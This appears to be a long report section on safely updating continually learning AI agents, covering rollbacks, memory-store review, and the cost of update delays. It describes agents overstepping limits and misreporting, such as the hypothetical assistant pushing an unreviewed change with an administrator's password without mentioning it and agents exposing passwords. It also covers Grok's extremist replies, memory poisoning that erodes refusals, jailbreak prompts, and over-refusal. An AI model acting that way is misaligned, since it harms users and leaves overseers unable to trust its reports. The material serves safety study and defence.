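In July 2025, xAI took hours to disable its chatbot Grok after staff noticed its bad replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds Grok brought back a set of retired instructions, including ones to reply "just like a human", keep the post engaging and match the tone of the post. Grok began echoing extremist posts on the social network X, and it praised Hitler. Staff saw the bad replies on the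 morning of 8 July, but the company didn't disable the bot until the update had been live for 16 hours, at least three hours after staff knew. A written rule to switch the bot off first and investigate afterwards would have saved some of that time.

xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the effect, then deleted the old code and reorganised the system. That was a shutdown and repair more than a return to a saved version. The update had changed no weights, and the harmful part was old material that someone had left where the live system could load it. Developers who keep earlier prompts and checkpoints should store them where the serving copy can't reach them without a deliberate restore.

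### Keeping the next update from relearning the fault

A system that learns from its own users gets its training data from whichever version is live. Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle for Composer, so a bad version that stayed live for a day could supply the data for several updates.

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins after a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model's outputs contain more of it, and those outputs become training examples for the next model. The company removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. By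 then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress it.

Filtering by word works for goblins, but no particular word marks flattery or dishonesty, and models can pick up traits from data that shows no sign of them. It is safer to quarantine by version, excluding everything the faulty version produced, whether or not it looks harmful. The logs make this possible if each record includes the versions of the model, prompt and tools that produced it. In the invented example, a fault that reached all users for two days would put two million conversations into quarantine.

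How long learning should stay off after a rollback depends on what caused it. The system that Sadeghian and colleagues tested has two kinds of hold on retraining. If the model had trained on corrupted data, it cannot retrain until the corruption clears or a long time limit passes. If the new model was simply worse, a severe enough decline in the restored model can override the hold. In one follow-up test, these separate rules let the system start learning again where a single waiting period did not. But on the stream designed to test recovery from corrupted data, the system rolled back as intended and still scored lower than systems that kept retraining.

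Quarantined conversations are worth keeping to help repair the model. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) started with models that gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time after training on bad medical answers. Brief training on the same questions with correct answers lowered the rate to 2.4%, while the same amount of training on general conversations lowered it only to 14.9%. The corrected models still scored more than 10 points below the original model's 85.5 on the medical task.

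A repaired model is a new candidate and needs a full review, while an earlier release has already had one. For the hypothetical assistant, it therefore makes sense to roll back first and repair afterwards.

### Saving the good learning

Returning to the previous release discards the whole week's learning, most of which was probably fine. Nightly checkpoints preserve more of it. If a quick test shows that the fault first appeared on the fifth night, restoring the fourth night's checkpoint keeps more than half of the week's learning and removes the fault.

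That checkpoint has never had its own review, so the developer can't release it immediately. The developer can return users to the previous release on the day staff confirm the fault, while reviewers spend three days on the fourth night's checkpoint. If it passes, users regain the learning from four of the seven nights. The learning copy can then train again on the conversations from the other three, leaving out anything in quarantine.

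*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some reason to expect a good checkpoint partway through training. The researchers induced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models to write insecure code, and saved a checkpoint every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In 71% of the cases with misbehaviour, choosing an earlier checkpoint avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

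When a system drifts slowly, every updated version contains some drift, so restoring an earlier one only reduces it. If safety damage grows with the fourth power of training time, as Springer and colleagues argue it can, going back to the midpoint would remove fifteen-sixteenths of the damage and lose half of the learning. If the damage grows steadily instead, going back to the midpoint would remove only half of it.

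### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes what the system does next, but it can't recall an email that the agent has sent or restore a customer's deleted files. Suppose a faulty version of the invented assistant stayed live for 16 hours, as Grok's update did, and handled about 670,000 conversations. If one in 10,000 of them left a security hole in a customer's code, about 67 holes would remain after the rollback. The developer would need the logs to find them and would have to tell the customers.

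*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before the trial and restricting them. For the rest, it recommends preparing compensating actions, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency added guidance on agents to the Australian standard. The guidance includes emergency shutdown, a return to the last known safe state, and ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

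Outputs can also spread beyond the developer's control, since a faulty answer can end up in a customer's documents or in another company's training data. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI had to take down Grok's posts as a separate task, and readers could already have copied them. Notes that a bad version wrote to a shared memory store also remain after the weights are changed, and the restored model will read them.

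Users may not want the old version back, or may not want to give it up. After the Grok incident, some complained about the fix and called for the return of the extremist persona. In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, users who had grown attached to the older model's familiar behaviour protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days.

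This can make a successful rollback look like a failure. If the faulty version of the invented assistant refused less often, users will rate the restored version lower and complain about it more, and a release rule based on satisfaction would favour the version the developer had just withdrawn. The learning copy would also train on those complaints. For the first weeks after a rollback, the developer should keep ratings of the restored refusals out of the reward, or the learning copy will begin to relearn the fault.

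## Reviewing changes to an agent's stored memory

Restoring old weights doesn't undo changes to an agent's notes, so a system with a memory store needs an approval step for the notes too. Notes are easier to review than weights because reviewers can compare the old and new versions line by line and see exactly what the agent added, changed or removed. Suppose the example assistant adds this line to a customer's notes: "Skip the security scan on small changes, because the team finds it slow." A reviewer can see the line and reject it. If the assistant had learned the same habit through its weights, reviewers would find it only if one of their tests happened to cover security scans on small changes.

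*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter can also check what the agent stored, instead of everything it saw. The agent might read a 3,000-word conversation and store only twenty words. Deleting a bad note takes effect in the next session and doesn't require testing new weights.

### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for companies that build agents on its models, gained memory in April 2026. A memory store is a folder of text files that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make each one read-only or read-write. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside personal stores that they can also write to. A log records every change, along with the agent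 and session that made it.

Developers can use these features to review changes before they are shared, but they have to set up that review themselves. By default, sessions have read-write access, and a change one session makes to a store reaches the other sessions that share it. The log helps reviewers find a bad note afterwards, but it doesn't stop the note from reaching other sessions. To prevent that, the developer can make the shared store read-only, give each session a separate store to write in, and copy notes across only after review.

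According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the service keeps each version of a memory for 30 days, and keeps recent versions longer if the memory is still in the store. There is no restore command, so a developer who wants an old version has to fetch its text and write it back. Returning a whole store to an earlier state means doing this for every memory that has changed since. Deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in the log until they expire, but deleting the store erases every version.

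Thirty days is short compared with the time slow faults take to appear. The hypothetical assistant's tests need four to eight weeks to detect a loss of 1 point a week, and by then the early versions of a frequently edited note may be gone. To keep those versions, the assistant's developer would have to export a copy of the stores every week.

In May 2026 Anthropic added a process called dreaming to Claude Managed Agents. Dreaming was still a research preview late in the year. In a dream, a model reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Over minutes or hours, it merges duplicate notes, replaces outdated or contradicted ones with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can have the memory updated automatically or review the changes first. In its own tests, the legal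 AI company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, a gain that could tempt developers to choose the automatic setting.

Anthropic's *Dreams* states that a dream never modifies its input but writes a new, separate store, which the developer can attach to later sessions or discard. The developer can therefore treat the new store as a candidate and roll back to the old one for as long as they keep it. The dream's transcript also stays available, so a reviewer can check which sessions the dream read.

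A developer who automates the switch has to account for two problems. A failed or cancelled dream leaves a half-written store, so the software has to check that the dream finished before attaching the result. Keeping the latest value is also a mistake when that value is wrong. For example, if a customer's security team set a rule in March and one user contradicted it in June, a dream could keep the June version.

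### Other kinds of memory

OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer, keeps its memory as plain text files and reads and writes them directly, with no search system or summariser in between. Anyone can open the files, but every note the agent writes takes effect immediately.

Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to their agents, checks each new note against the stored ones and merges duplicates. This leaves less to read, but it doesn't test whether a note is true.

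Some memory stores contain no sentences that a reviewer could object to. The agent in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) records each situation it met, the action it took and a score for how well things went afterwards. When a similar situation comes up, the agent calculates V, the average score over all the similar records, and Q, the average over those in which it took a particular action. It then adds β × (Q − V) to the model's own score for that action, where the developer chooses β.

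Suppose the average value over similar records is 0.5, and the average when the agent skipped the tests is 0.9. With β at 5, skipping the tests adds 5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 2 to its logit, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4 compared with an action of average value. A reviewer could read every record without finding a recommendation to skip tests, because the rule exists only in the averages. The method does limit this shift, since the formula is the exact solution to maximising the expected gain minus a KL penalty, and a smaller β keeps the agent closer to the frozen model.

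### Agents that became less safe as their notes grew

Most agents keep their notes as text, and several groups have measured how safety changes as those notes accumulate. The model weights stayed fixed in all the experiments below.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that learns strategies from its earlier attempts. They ran it on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds on a standard set of real software bugs and recorded what had worked. The researchers then gave it those strategies and asked it for harmful code.

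| | Before learning | After three rounds | After, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Reminding the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently recovered only 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost.

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with another model. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A weekly review could easily take place just before such a change and miss it. The record that caused the change was also accurate, since the customer did get a refund and was pleased.

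Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites. All seven models tested then complied with harmful requests more often. To check whether the agents' notes or just the longer prompt caused this, the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that the attacker got the agent to carry out.

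| Model | No notes | With notes | Same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop, which makes the agent more ready to act. Giving it more notes at a time made this worse. When Zhao and colleagues mixed in notes about refusing harmful tasks, the agents behaved more safely but also began to fail at harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

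Length alone can affect behavior when the context is much longer. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that at 200,000 tokens of context, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%. Zhao and colleagues retrieved only three notes at a time, so their control doesn't rule out such effects in an agent that loads its whole history.

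These results make a case for a kind of update limit, a cap on how many notes the agent reads at once and how far back they go. The evidence for an age limit comes from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight memory designs on simulated office work, using test requests chosen because they had already caused trouble in a pilot. Designs that searched the whole history eventually mishandled 30 to 50% of these requests because of something in memory. The design that kept only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10 and 20%, however long it ran.

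### Notes that are harmless one at a time

Zhao and colleagues used notes from harmless tasks, so a reviewer reading them one by one would have had little reason to reject any. The invented assistant might save three notes about a customer: the team dislikes long warnings, small fixes can go out without a second reviewer, and the administrator's password works when the ordinary login fails. Each note accurately records what someone told the assistant, but together they could lead it to push an unreviewed change with the administrator's password and not mention it.

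*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on notes like these. Its misleading entries were mostly accurate but left out a caveat or turned one success, such as coffee curing a headache, into a general rule. Nine models answered questions in three rounds, and each answer was saved to memory. In one version, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. The table shows how often GPT-5, the least easily misled of the nine at the start, gave an unsafe answer in that version.

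| GPT-5, with biased feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 73% | 78% |
| Safety instructions | 29% | 60% | 65% |
| Tools to check and correct notes | 16% | 44% | 46% |

The tools let the model look up facts on the web and rewrite a misleading note before answering. They helped much more than instructions did, but the rate still nearly tripled. Most models also got worse at spotting misleading notes as the rounds went on. The tools helped less on tasks where the agent followed stored workflows.

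Reviewers can miss a problem if they read only the new notes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave OpenClaw and a similar agent a stored workflow that would expose passwords if the agent followed it uncritically. They then padded the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer notes. Across seven combinations of agent and model, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents exposed passwords more often as the padding grew. Claude Opus 4.6 worsened least. No agent pointed out the danger. A reviewer comparing the memory before and after the padding would have seen only the routine notes being added, because the dangerous workflow hadn't changed.

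Reviewers therefore have to test the agent with its notes attached, as well as read them.

### More notes than anyone can read

Suppose the invented assistant stores a 50-word note from one in every hundred conversations. That makes 70,000 notes a week, or 3.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 233 hours, or about three working days each for ten people. Their attention would fade long before the end, as it does in other repetitive reviews.

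A language model can read every change to an agent's memory and pass a small share to people, but it will miss a lot. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted distorted facts in an agent's memory. Without a hint that something had gone wrong, the model diagnosing the memory found no fault in two thirds of the cases. With a hint, it mostly blamed the step that wrote the answer, because the false record seemed to support it.

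Al-Tawaha and colleagues had more success with a monitor that runs when the agent retrieves notes, before it answers. The monitor checks for signs that the notes don't match the request, such as a note about a different patient. It caught 97% of the violations in a simulated medical practice and 98% at a simulated university. Judging from its other scores, roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical practice and more than half at the university. A false alarm needn't do much harm here, since the system can answer without the suspect note.

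Summaries give reviewers less to read but can add errors. In one case from the same study, two emails offered two employees severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. The memory system condensed these into a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000, although no email had offered that employee anything. Dreaming also condenses notes across sessions, and because it reorganises the whole store, a line-by-line comparison may mark almost everything as changed. A developer could require each rewritten note to list the notes it came from. Reviewers could then focus on checking lines that add a number, a permission or a general rule against those notes.

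One dream covers at most 100 sessions, so the hypothetical developer would need 10,000 dreams every night to cover a day's conversations. People could review only a sample of the results.

### One store, many agents

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured how readily an agent repeats an error from a shared memory store. They ran teams of six agents that wrote to one store, then asked another agent questions that it could answer only from that store. When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the agent repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of cases. When the store also held a true claim, the agent gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases.

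The researchers also compared rules for admitting a claim to the store. A language model did badly as a judge. Claude Opus 5, judging claims from agents that ran on the same model, admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones, so it rejected more than half of both without telling them apart. Mem0's merging of duplicates mostly combined new false claims with false ones already in the store. A-MemGuard, a published defence that checks whether a claim agrees with its cited sources, admitted nearly all the false claims for three of the four models because the sources themselves were wrong.

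The best rule admitted a claim only if it came from an authoritative type of source and nothing contradicted it. The agent gave a false answer in 6 to 9% of cases under this rule, compared with 22 to 47% under other rules that still let it answer regularly. This is evidence for limiting write access by source, but the method depends on accurate source labels. When the researchers labelled a reworded falsehood as an official register entry, the agent repeated it 70% of the time.

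Accepting or rejecting a new note by majority vote among the existing notes is a worse idea. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied a store to which an agent kept adding its own conclusions. Even with no attacker and an agent writing in good faith from what it had read, the store could become 99% false. Once most of the notes were false, a majority rule accepted false notes and rejected corrections. Li, Wang and colleagues saw much less of this feedback. When they stopped agents from reading the shared store, about as many false claims still entered it, which suggests that most came from outside sources. But their teams of agents ran for only six rounds, and the danger is greater for a store that grows for months without outside facts to correct it.

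Deleting a bad note doesn't remove what agents have already derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how a correction can reach one agent while another keeps a rule based on the error, in a store the first agent isn't allowed to edit. Ordinary delays cause a milder version of the problem. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of one agent updating a shipping address while another keeps using the old one. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports research in which biased evaluations in shared memory influenced later agents, and the researchers found no safe level of contamination.

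Claude Managed Agents records memory reads and writes in each session's history. After finding a bad note, a developer can list the sessions that read it and inspect what they wrote next. This should find most notes based directly on the bad one, but if a session passed the error on through an email or a document, the memory store has no record of that transfer.

Using separate memory stores from the start limits the damage a false note can do. Anthropic recommends one store for each user and another for shared knowledge. If each of the invented developer's 500 business customers has its own store, a false note in one affects only that customer. The drawback is that the agent has to learn each useful lesson separately for every customer.

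### Testing with the real history

Testing an agent together with its memory requires a realistic memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites AI safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that developers may be able to fabricate a memory as large as a real one, but will struggle to imitate the chains of cause and effect in it. In a real memory, for example, a user's complaint in May might lead to a workaround in June, which becomes the agent's habit by August.

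A developer can test on copies of real memory stores, which avoids fabricating anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved an agent's memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 requests to each copy, in read-only mode so that the test didn't add to it. They also sent each request to the same model with no memory. This comparison matters because the agent's work changes over time. When they ran an agent through one Enron employee's emails, violations rose over time with or without memory, as the company neared collapse and the messages became more sensitive.

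The hypothetical developer could copy 100 memory stores a week, with customers' permission, and run 40 requests on each copy, with and without the notes, which takes only 8,000 replies. It should repeat the test whenever it releases new weights, because otherwise reviewers will approve the model based on how it behaves with an empty memory, which few long-standing users have. The test doesn't cover notes that the agent has yet to write, and 100 stores out of perhaps millions will miss rare combinations of notes.

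The developer could then set a different gate for each kind of store:

| Store (invented example) | Who can write | Who can read | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal notes | The assistant, at any time | That user's sessions | Automatic scan, a cap on length and age, and weekly tests on sampled copies |
| One company's notes | A weekly dream, from its staff's sessions | That company's sessions | Someone at the company reads the changes |
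| Notes for all customers | The developer's staff | Every session, read-only | The full three-day review, with the old store kept |

The personal notes have the weakest approval check, and a user who wants malware could fill them with reasons for the assistant to help. If tests show that a user's notes have made the assistant refuse less often, the developer can restore an earlier copy. The developer should test that copy too, since the user may have been adding reasons for weeks.

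## What delay and limits cost in capability and responsiveness

Every check makes users wait for what the system has learned. In the invented example, with weekly batches, a three-day review and a four-day staged release, a learned change takes ten days on average to reach all users. The harm from that wait depends mostly on how fast the right answers change. Statisticians have worked out a simple version of this problem in detail.

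### Learning in a few batches

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options that give random rewards, without knowing which has the highest average reward. Its regret over T rounds is the expected total reward from always choosing the best option, minus the learner's own expected total reward. In the batched version, the learner can see results and change its choices only at the end of each batch. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) was motivated by clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and use one group's results to plan the next.

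The method tries two options equally often in each batch and then runs a statistical test. If one option is clearly better, the learner uses it from then on. If no test finds a clear winner, the learner uses whichever option has the higher average so far for the last batch.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. With M batches, the worst-case regret grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). For a million rounds, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, this gives:

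| Batches | Exponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (one per round) | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Learning in five batches works almost as well as learning in a million. The number of batches needed grows only as log log T, where T is the number of decisions. A few batches are enough because a large difference between options shows up quickly, while a small one takes a long time to find but does little harm in the meantime.

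The batches have to be the right length, though. In the five-batch schedule, they end after about 1,250, 44,000, 263,000, 640,000 and 1,000,000 rounds. The invented assistant has a million conversations a day, so its first batch would end in under two minutes, too soon for any human review. With a weekly schedule, the first batch would be seven million conversations. If the assistant split them evenly between two ways of answering, 3.5 million would get the worse one.

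Developers can avoid this delay when they know the options beforehand. Reviewers can approve both ways of answering, and software can then switch between them within minutes without a new decision.

A coding assistant's best answer also depends on the request. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, studied problems where the best option varies smoothly with the situation, and found that a nearly constant number of updates can perform as well as updating after every round. But their learner chooses from a fixed list of options, while a language model can learn entirely new behaviors.

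Delay has a similarly mild effect in a stable environment. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that when average rewards don't change, late results add regret that depends on how many results are outstanding at once. With a fixed delay, this added regret stays about the same however long the system runs.

### When the best answer changes

These results weaken when the rewards can change. Joulani and colleagues found that delay then multiplies regret instead of adding to it. Suppose a system makes one decision a day and learns each result eight days late. Their method runs nine copies of the learner in turn, so each copy gets the result of its last decision before it makes another. If one learner's regret over n decisions is √n without delay, nine copies making n/9 decisions each have a total regret of 9 × √(n/9) = 3√n, which is three times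 as much.

Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, studied rewards that can follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the learner. Over T rounds split into B batches, regret is then at least on the order of T/B. With K options, a learner needs about √(T/K) batches to match one that updates every round. For a million rounds and two options, that is about 700 batches instead of five.

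Old evidence also loses its value. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) proposes discarding everything learned at regular intervals. For K options and T rounds, the interval is (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, where V is the total amount by which average rewards may change. With two options and a million rounds, it is about 11,000 rounds when V is 1 and about 2,400 when V is 10. If V grows in proportion to T, the interval stays the same length, so the learner never gathers enough evidence to stop making serious mistakes.

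Some of what a coding assistant has to learn is stable, and some keeps changing. The rules of an established programming language hardly change, so a week's delay in learning them better does little harm. Software libraries change whenever someone releases a new version. People who want malware change their requests in response to each refusal, which is close to Esfandiari and colleagues' worst case.

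### What old models lose

The best measurements come from systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos, because their operators have updated models from live use for years. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that even a 3% improvement has a significant effect on the whole system. *Monolith* (2022), which describes a recommendation system in production, concludes that the interval between updates should be as short as possible.

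Monolith's engineers also let different parts of the live model come from different versions, which saved network traffic. This would be a problem for an approval gate, because reviewers who approved Monday's and Tuesday's versions would not have tested a model that combined parts of both.

*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss from pausing updates for an hour on two public advertising datasets and one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It reports the loss in AUC, the chance that a model ranks something the user clicked above something the user ignored. The table compares each policy with sending all changes every ten minutes.

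| Policy | Avazu | Criteo | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates for an hour | −0.19% | −2.24% | −1.29% |
| Only the largest 5% of changes | −0.05% | −0.06% | −0.07% |
| Only the largest 10% of changes | −0.05% | −0.04% | −0.03% |

Sending a small part of each update kept between 74% and 98% of the benefit. Yu and colleagues, who built a competing system, regard even these losses as expensive, citing industry studies in which AUC gains of 0.03 to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4 to 2.4%. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to limit updates, but the developer can't simply copy the rule, which keeps the largest weight changes and drops the small ones, because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on a model's values.

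Recommenders depend on what is popular now, so delays of minutes matter. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) examines longer delays in Yandex's search advertising. In its system, a large model reads a person's long history and stores a summary, and a small model combines that summary with the person's latest actions when an advertisement is needed. The deployed design improved click predictions by about 12 points on the paper's scale.

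The gain shrank by 0.38 points when the stored summaries were five days old and by 3.40 points when the large model was six months old. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing summaries quickly, but they are comparing five days with six months. If both losses build up steadily, the gain shrinks by about 0.08 points for each day the summaries age, four times the roughly 0.02 points for each day the model ages. At the model's rate, a ten-day wait for new weights would reduce the gain by about 0.19 points out of 12.

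A similar calculation for a coding assistant gives a small average loss. Suppose a year of learning would steadily raise the share of suggested edits that users keep by 5 percentage points. An assistant that always runs ten days behind would be 0.14 points worse than it could be, and the gap would not grow. The loss can be much larger after a sudden change. If a popular library changes and 1% of the assistant's million daily conversations involve it, ten days of outdated advice affects 100,000 conversations.

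Gates can also improve performance. *Trinity* (2026), which describes a recommender for new users, reports that some daily updates make the live model worse because the day's data was noisy. The system accepts a new checkpoint only if its AUC improves and its predicted click rates stay about as accurate as before, and otherwise keeps the old one. A weekly batch gives some of the same protection, since one unusual day has less influence on seven days of data.

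### Fewer generations

A wait costs more when each version helps to train the next. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, simulated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on three kinds of planning puzzle. One of them, Blocksworld, asks for the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. Each generation went through the same steps:

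1. The current model attempts 1,000 puzzles.
2. A program checks the answers and discards the wrong ones.
3. The researchers add the correct answers to those from earlier generations, and keep only the shortest plan for each puzzle.
4. They fine-tune the model on this collection to produce the next generation.

After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had risen by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in a puzzle about Mars rovers, and 196% in the box-pushing game Sokoban. Later generations also found longer plans, so they had learned more than how to format an answer. The Blocksworld figures show the effect of checking:

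| Generation | Solved, training on checked answers | Solved, training on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 110 | 71 |
| 2 | 132 | 82 |
| 3 | 149 | 84 |
| 4 | 142 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 79 |

Reaching the fifth generation would take less than a week with nightly releases and more than a month with weekly ones. But the first generation produced 56% of the total gain and the first three produced 95%, so a developer releasing weekly would have most of the gain within three weeks. The researchers tested each model on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would on new puzzles.

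In this experiment a program did the checking, so nobody had to release anything between generations. The invented developer could run such cycles on the learning copy and send only the last generation to the gate. Slow releases reduce the number of generations only when the learning needs real users' reactions, as Cursor's training method does.

Those generations also carry the most risk. Corrêa and colleagues proved that fine-tuning only on answers that pass a check moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. When users do the checking, by keeping some answers and rejecting others, their preferences become an unwritten reward. That reward could conflict with safety training, and a bias in it could build up over the generations. Faster cycles would improve planning skill sooner but would also speed up that drift.

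### Staff, computing and lost lessons

In the invented example, the staff time for review costs more than the computing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that realistic tests of a learning system will be expensive, and warns that companies may skip them, hoping that simpler tests give the right answer.

Update limits reduce how much a system learns. Bach and colleagues' method drops the training examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most. They also tried a stricter version that keeps only the examples with the smallest gradients. The table shows the share of unsafe replies and the average score on the tasks being learned.

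| Model | Unsafe replies, usual filter | Unsafe replies, stricter filter | Task score, usual filter | Task score, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% | 8.4% | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.3% | 13.3% | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.0% | 3.0% | 58.1 | 56.3 |

On Qwen3-4B, the stricter filter halved unsafe replies but lowered task performance by 1.8 points. Many developers would accept that trade-off, but a task average can hide the loss of a particular lesson. For a large model, limits that come with a guarantee would reduce performance far more.

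### Slower repairs

Batching and approval delay repairs as well as improvements. The delay matters most for attacks on a model's safeguards, because attackers can act before a fix is released. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) used Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems to prove that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, concluded from this in June 2026 that developers should keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

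The proof establishes that a successful prompt always exists, but not that it is easy to find. Vassilev aims to make the search take more resources than attackers have. That depends partly on how quickly defenders respond, since attackers soon reuse a working attack on other companies' systems with the same weakness. Attackers also have reason to search longer for an attack that stays useful for ten days than for one that stops working overnight.

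Suppose someone publishes a prompt that makes the invented assistant write malware, and people use it in 500 conversations a day. If the fix goes into the weekly batch, it reaches all users after 7 to 13 days, and the prompt will have worked 3,500 to 6,500 times by then. A fix that went live within a day would cut that to at most 500.

Many fixes don't have to go through the queue. NIST's recommendation concerns guardrails, which can include filters outside the model that check requests and answers. A developer can change a filter in an hour without touching the weights. Teaching the model itself to refuse the attack changes its values, even if the change is welcome, and can wait for the batch as long as the filter keeps blocking the attack.

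### The fast path and how it spreads

A quicker route for urgent repairs, with a shorter review, is safest when rules limit what can use it. The invented developer might adopt these:

- A fast fix may only restrict the assistant or return it to something reviewers have already approved. It can block a type of request, switch off a tool or restore an earlier release. It can't include new weights or a new reward.
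- Reviewers spend half a day on it. They check that it stops the fault and that the assistant still answers legitimate requests on the same subject.
- It expires when the next batch goes live unless the full review has approved it by then.
- Someone outside the team that asked for it counts the fast fixes and publishes the number inside the company each month.

Before OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, it changed the model's prompt overnight. That change would have qualified under the first rule if all it did was tell the model to flatter less. The rule would exclude a prompt edit that made the model more useful, however urgent the product team thought it was.

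When the ordinary route takes ten days and the fast one takes half a day, every team has a reason to call its change urgent, and a reviewer who refuses has to explain the delay to a customer. Software companies have already moved in this direction to some extent, as human review fell while the number of code changes rose.

In the invented example, reviewers have four spare days a week, enough for eight fast fixes. If teams sent that many, nobody would have time to repair a rejected batch. More fast fixes also raise the risk of harm. If one in a hundred had a harmful side effect that a full review would have caught, two fixes a month would give a 21% chance of at least one such effect in a year, while eight a week would produce about four a year.

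Fast fixes can also make the batch's test results out of date. Reviewers may spend three days testing a candidate with Monday's filters, but users then get it with filters that someone changed on Wednesday. A short rerun of the main tests on the final combination would catch the worst conflicts. If the number of fast fixes per month keeps rising, it is probably better to shorten the ordinary wait, for instance with smaller batches or a second team, because tighter rules alone would not remove the delay that leads people to use fast fixes.

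### Rivals without gates

A developer that reviews its updates may lose customers to one that doesn't. If systems learn at a steady rate, a ten-day review leaves the first developer ten days behind, which few customers would notice. The gap becomes serious if learning speeds up as systems improve, because each ten-day delay then means missing more progress. But in the planning experiment, most generations gained less than the one before.

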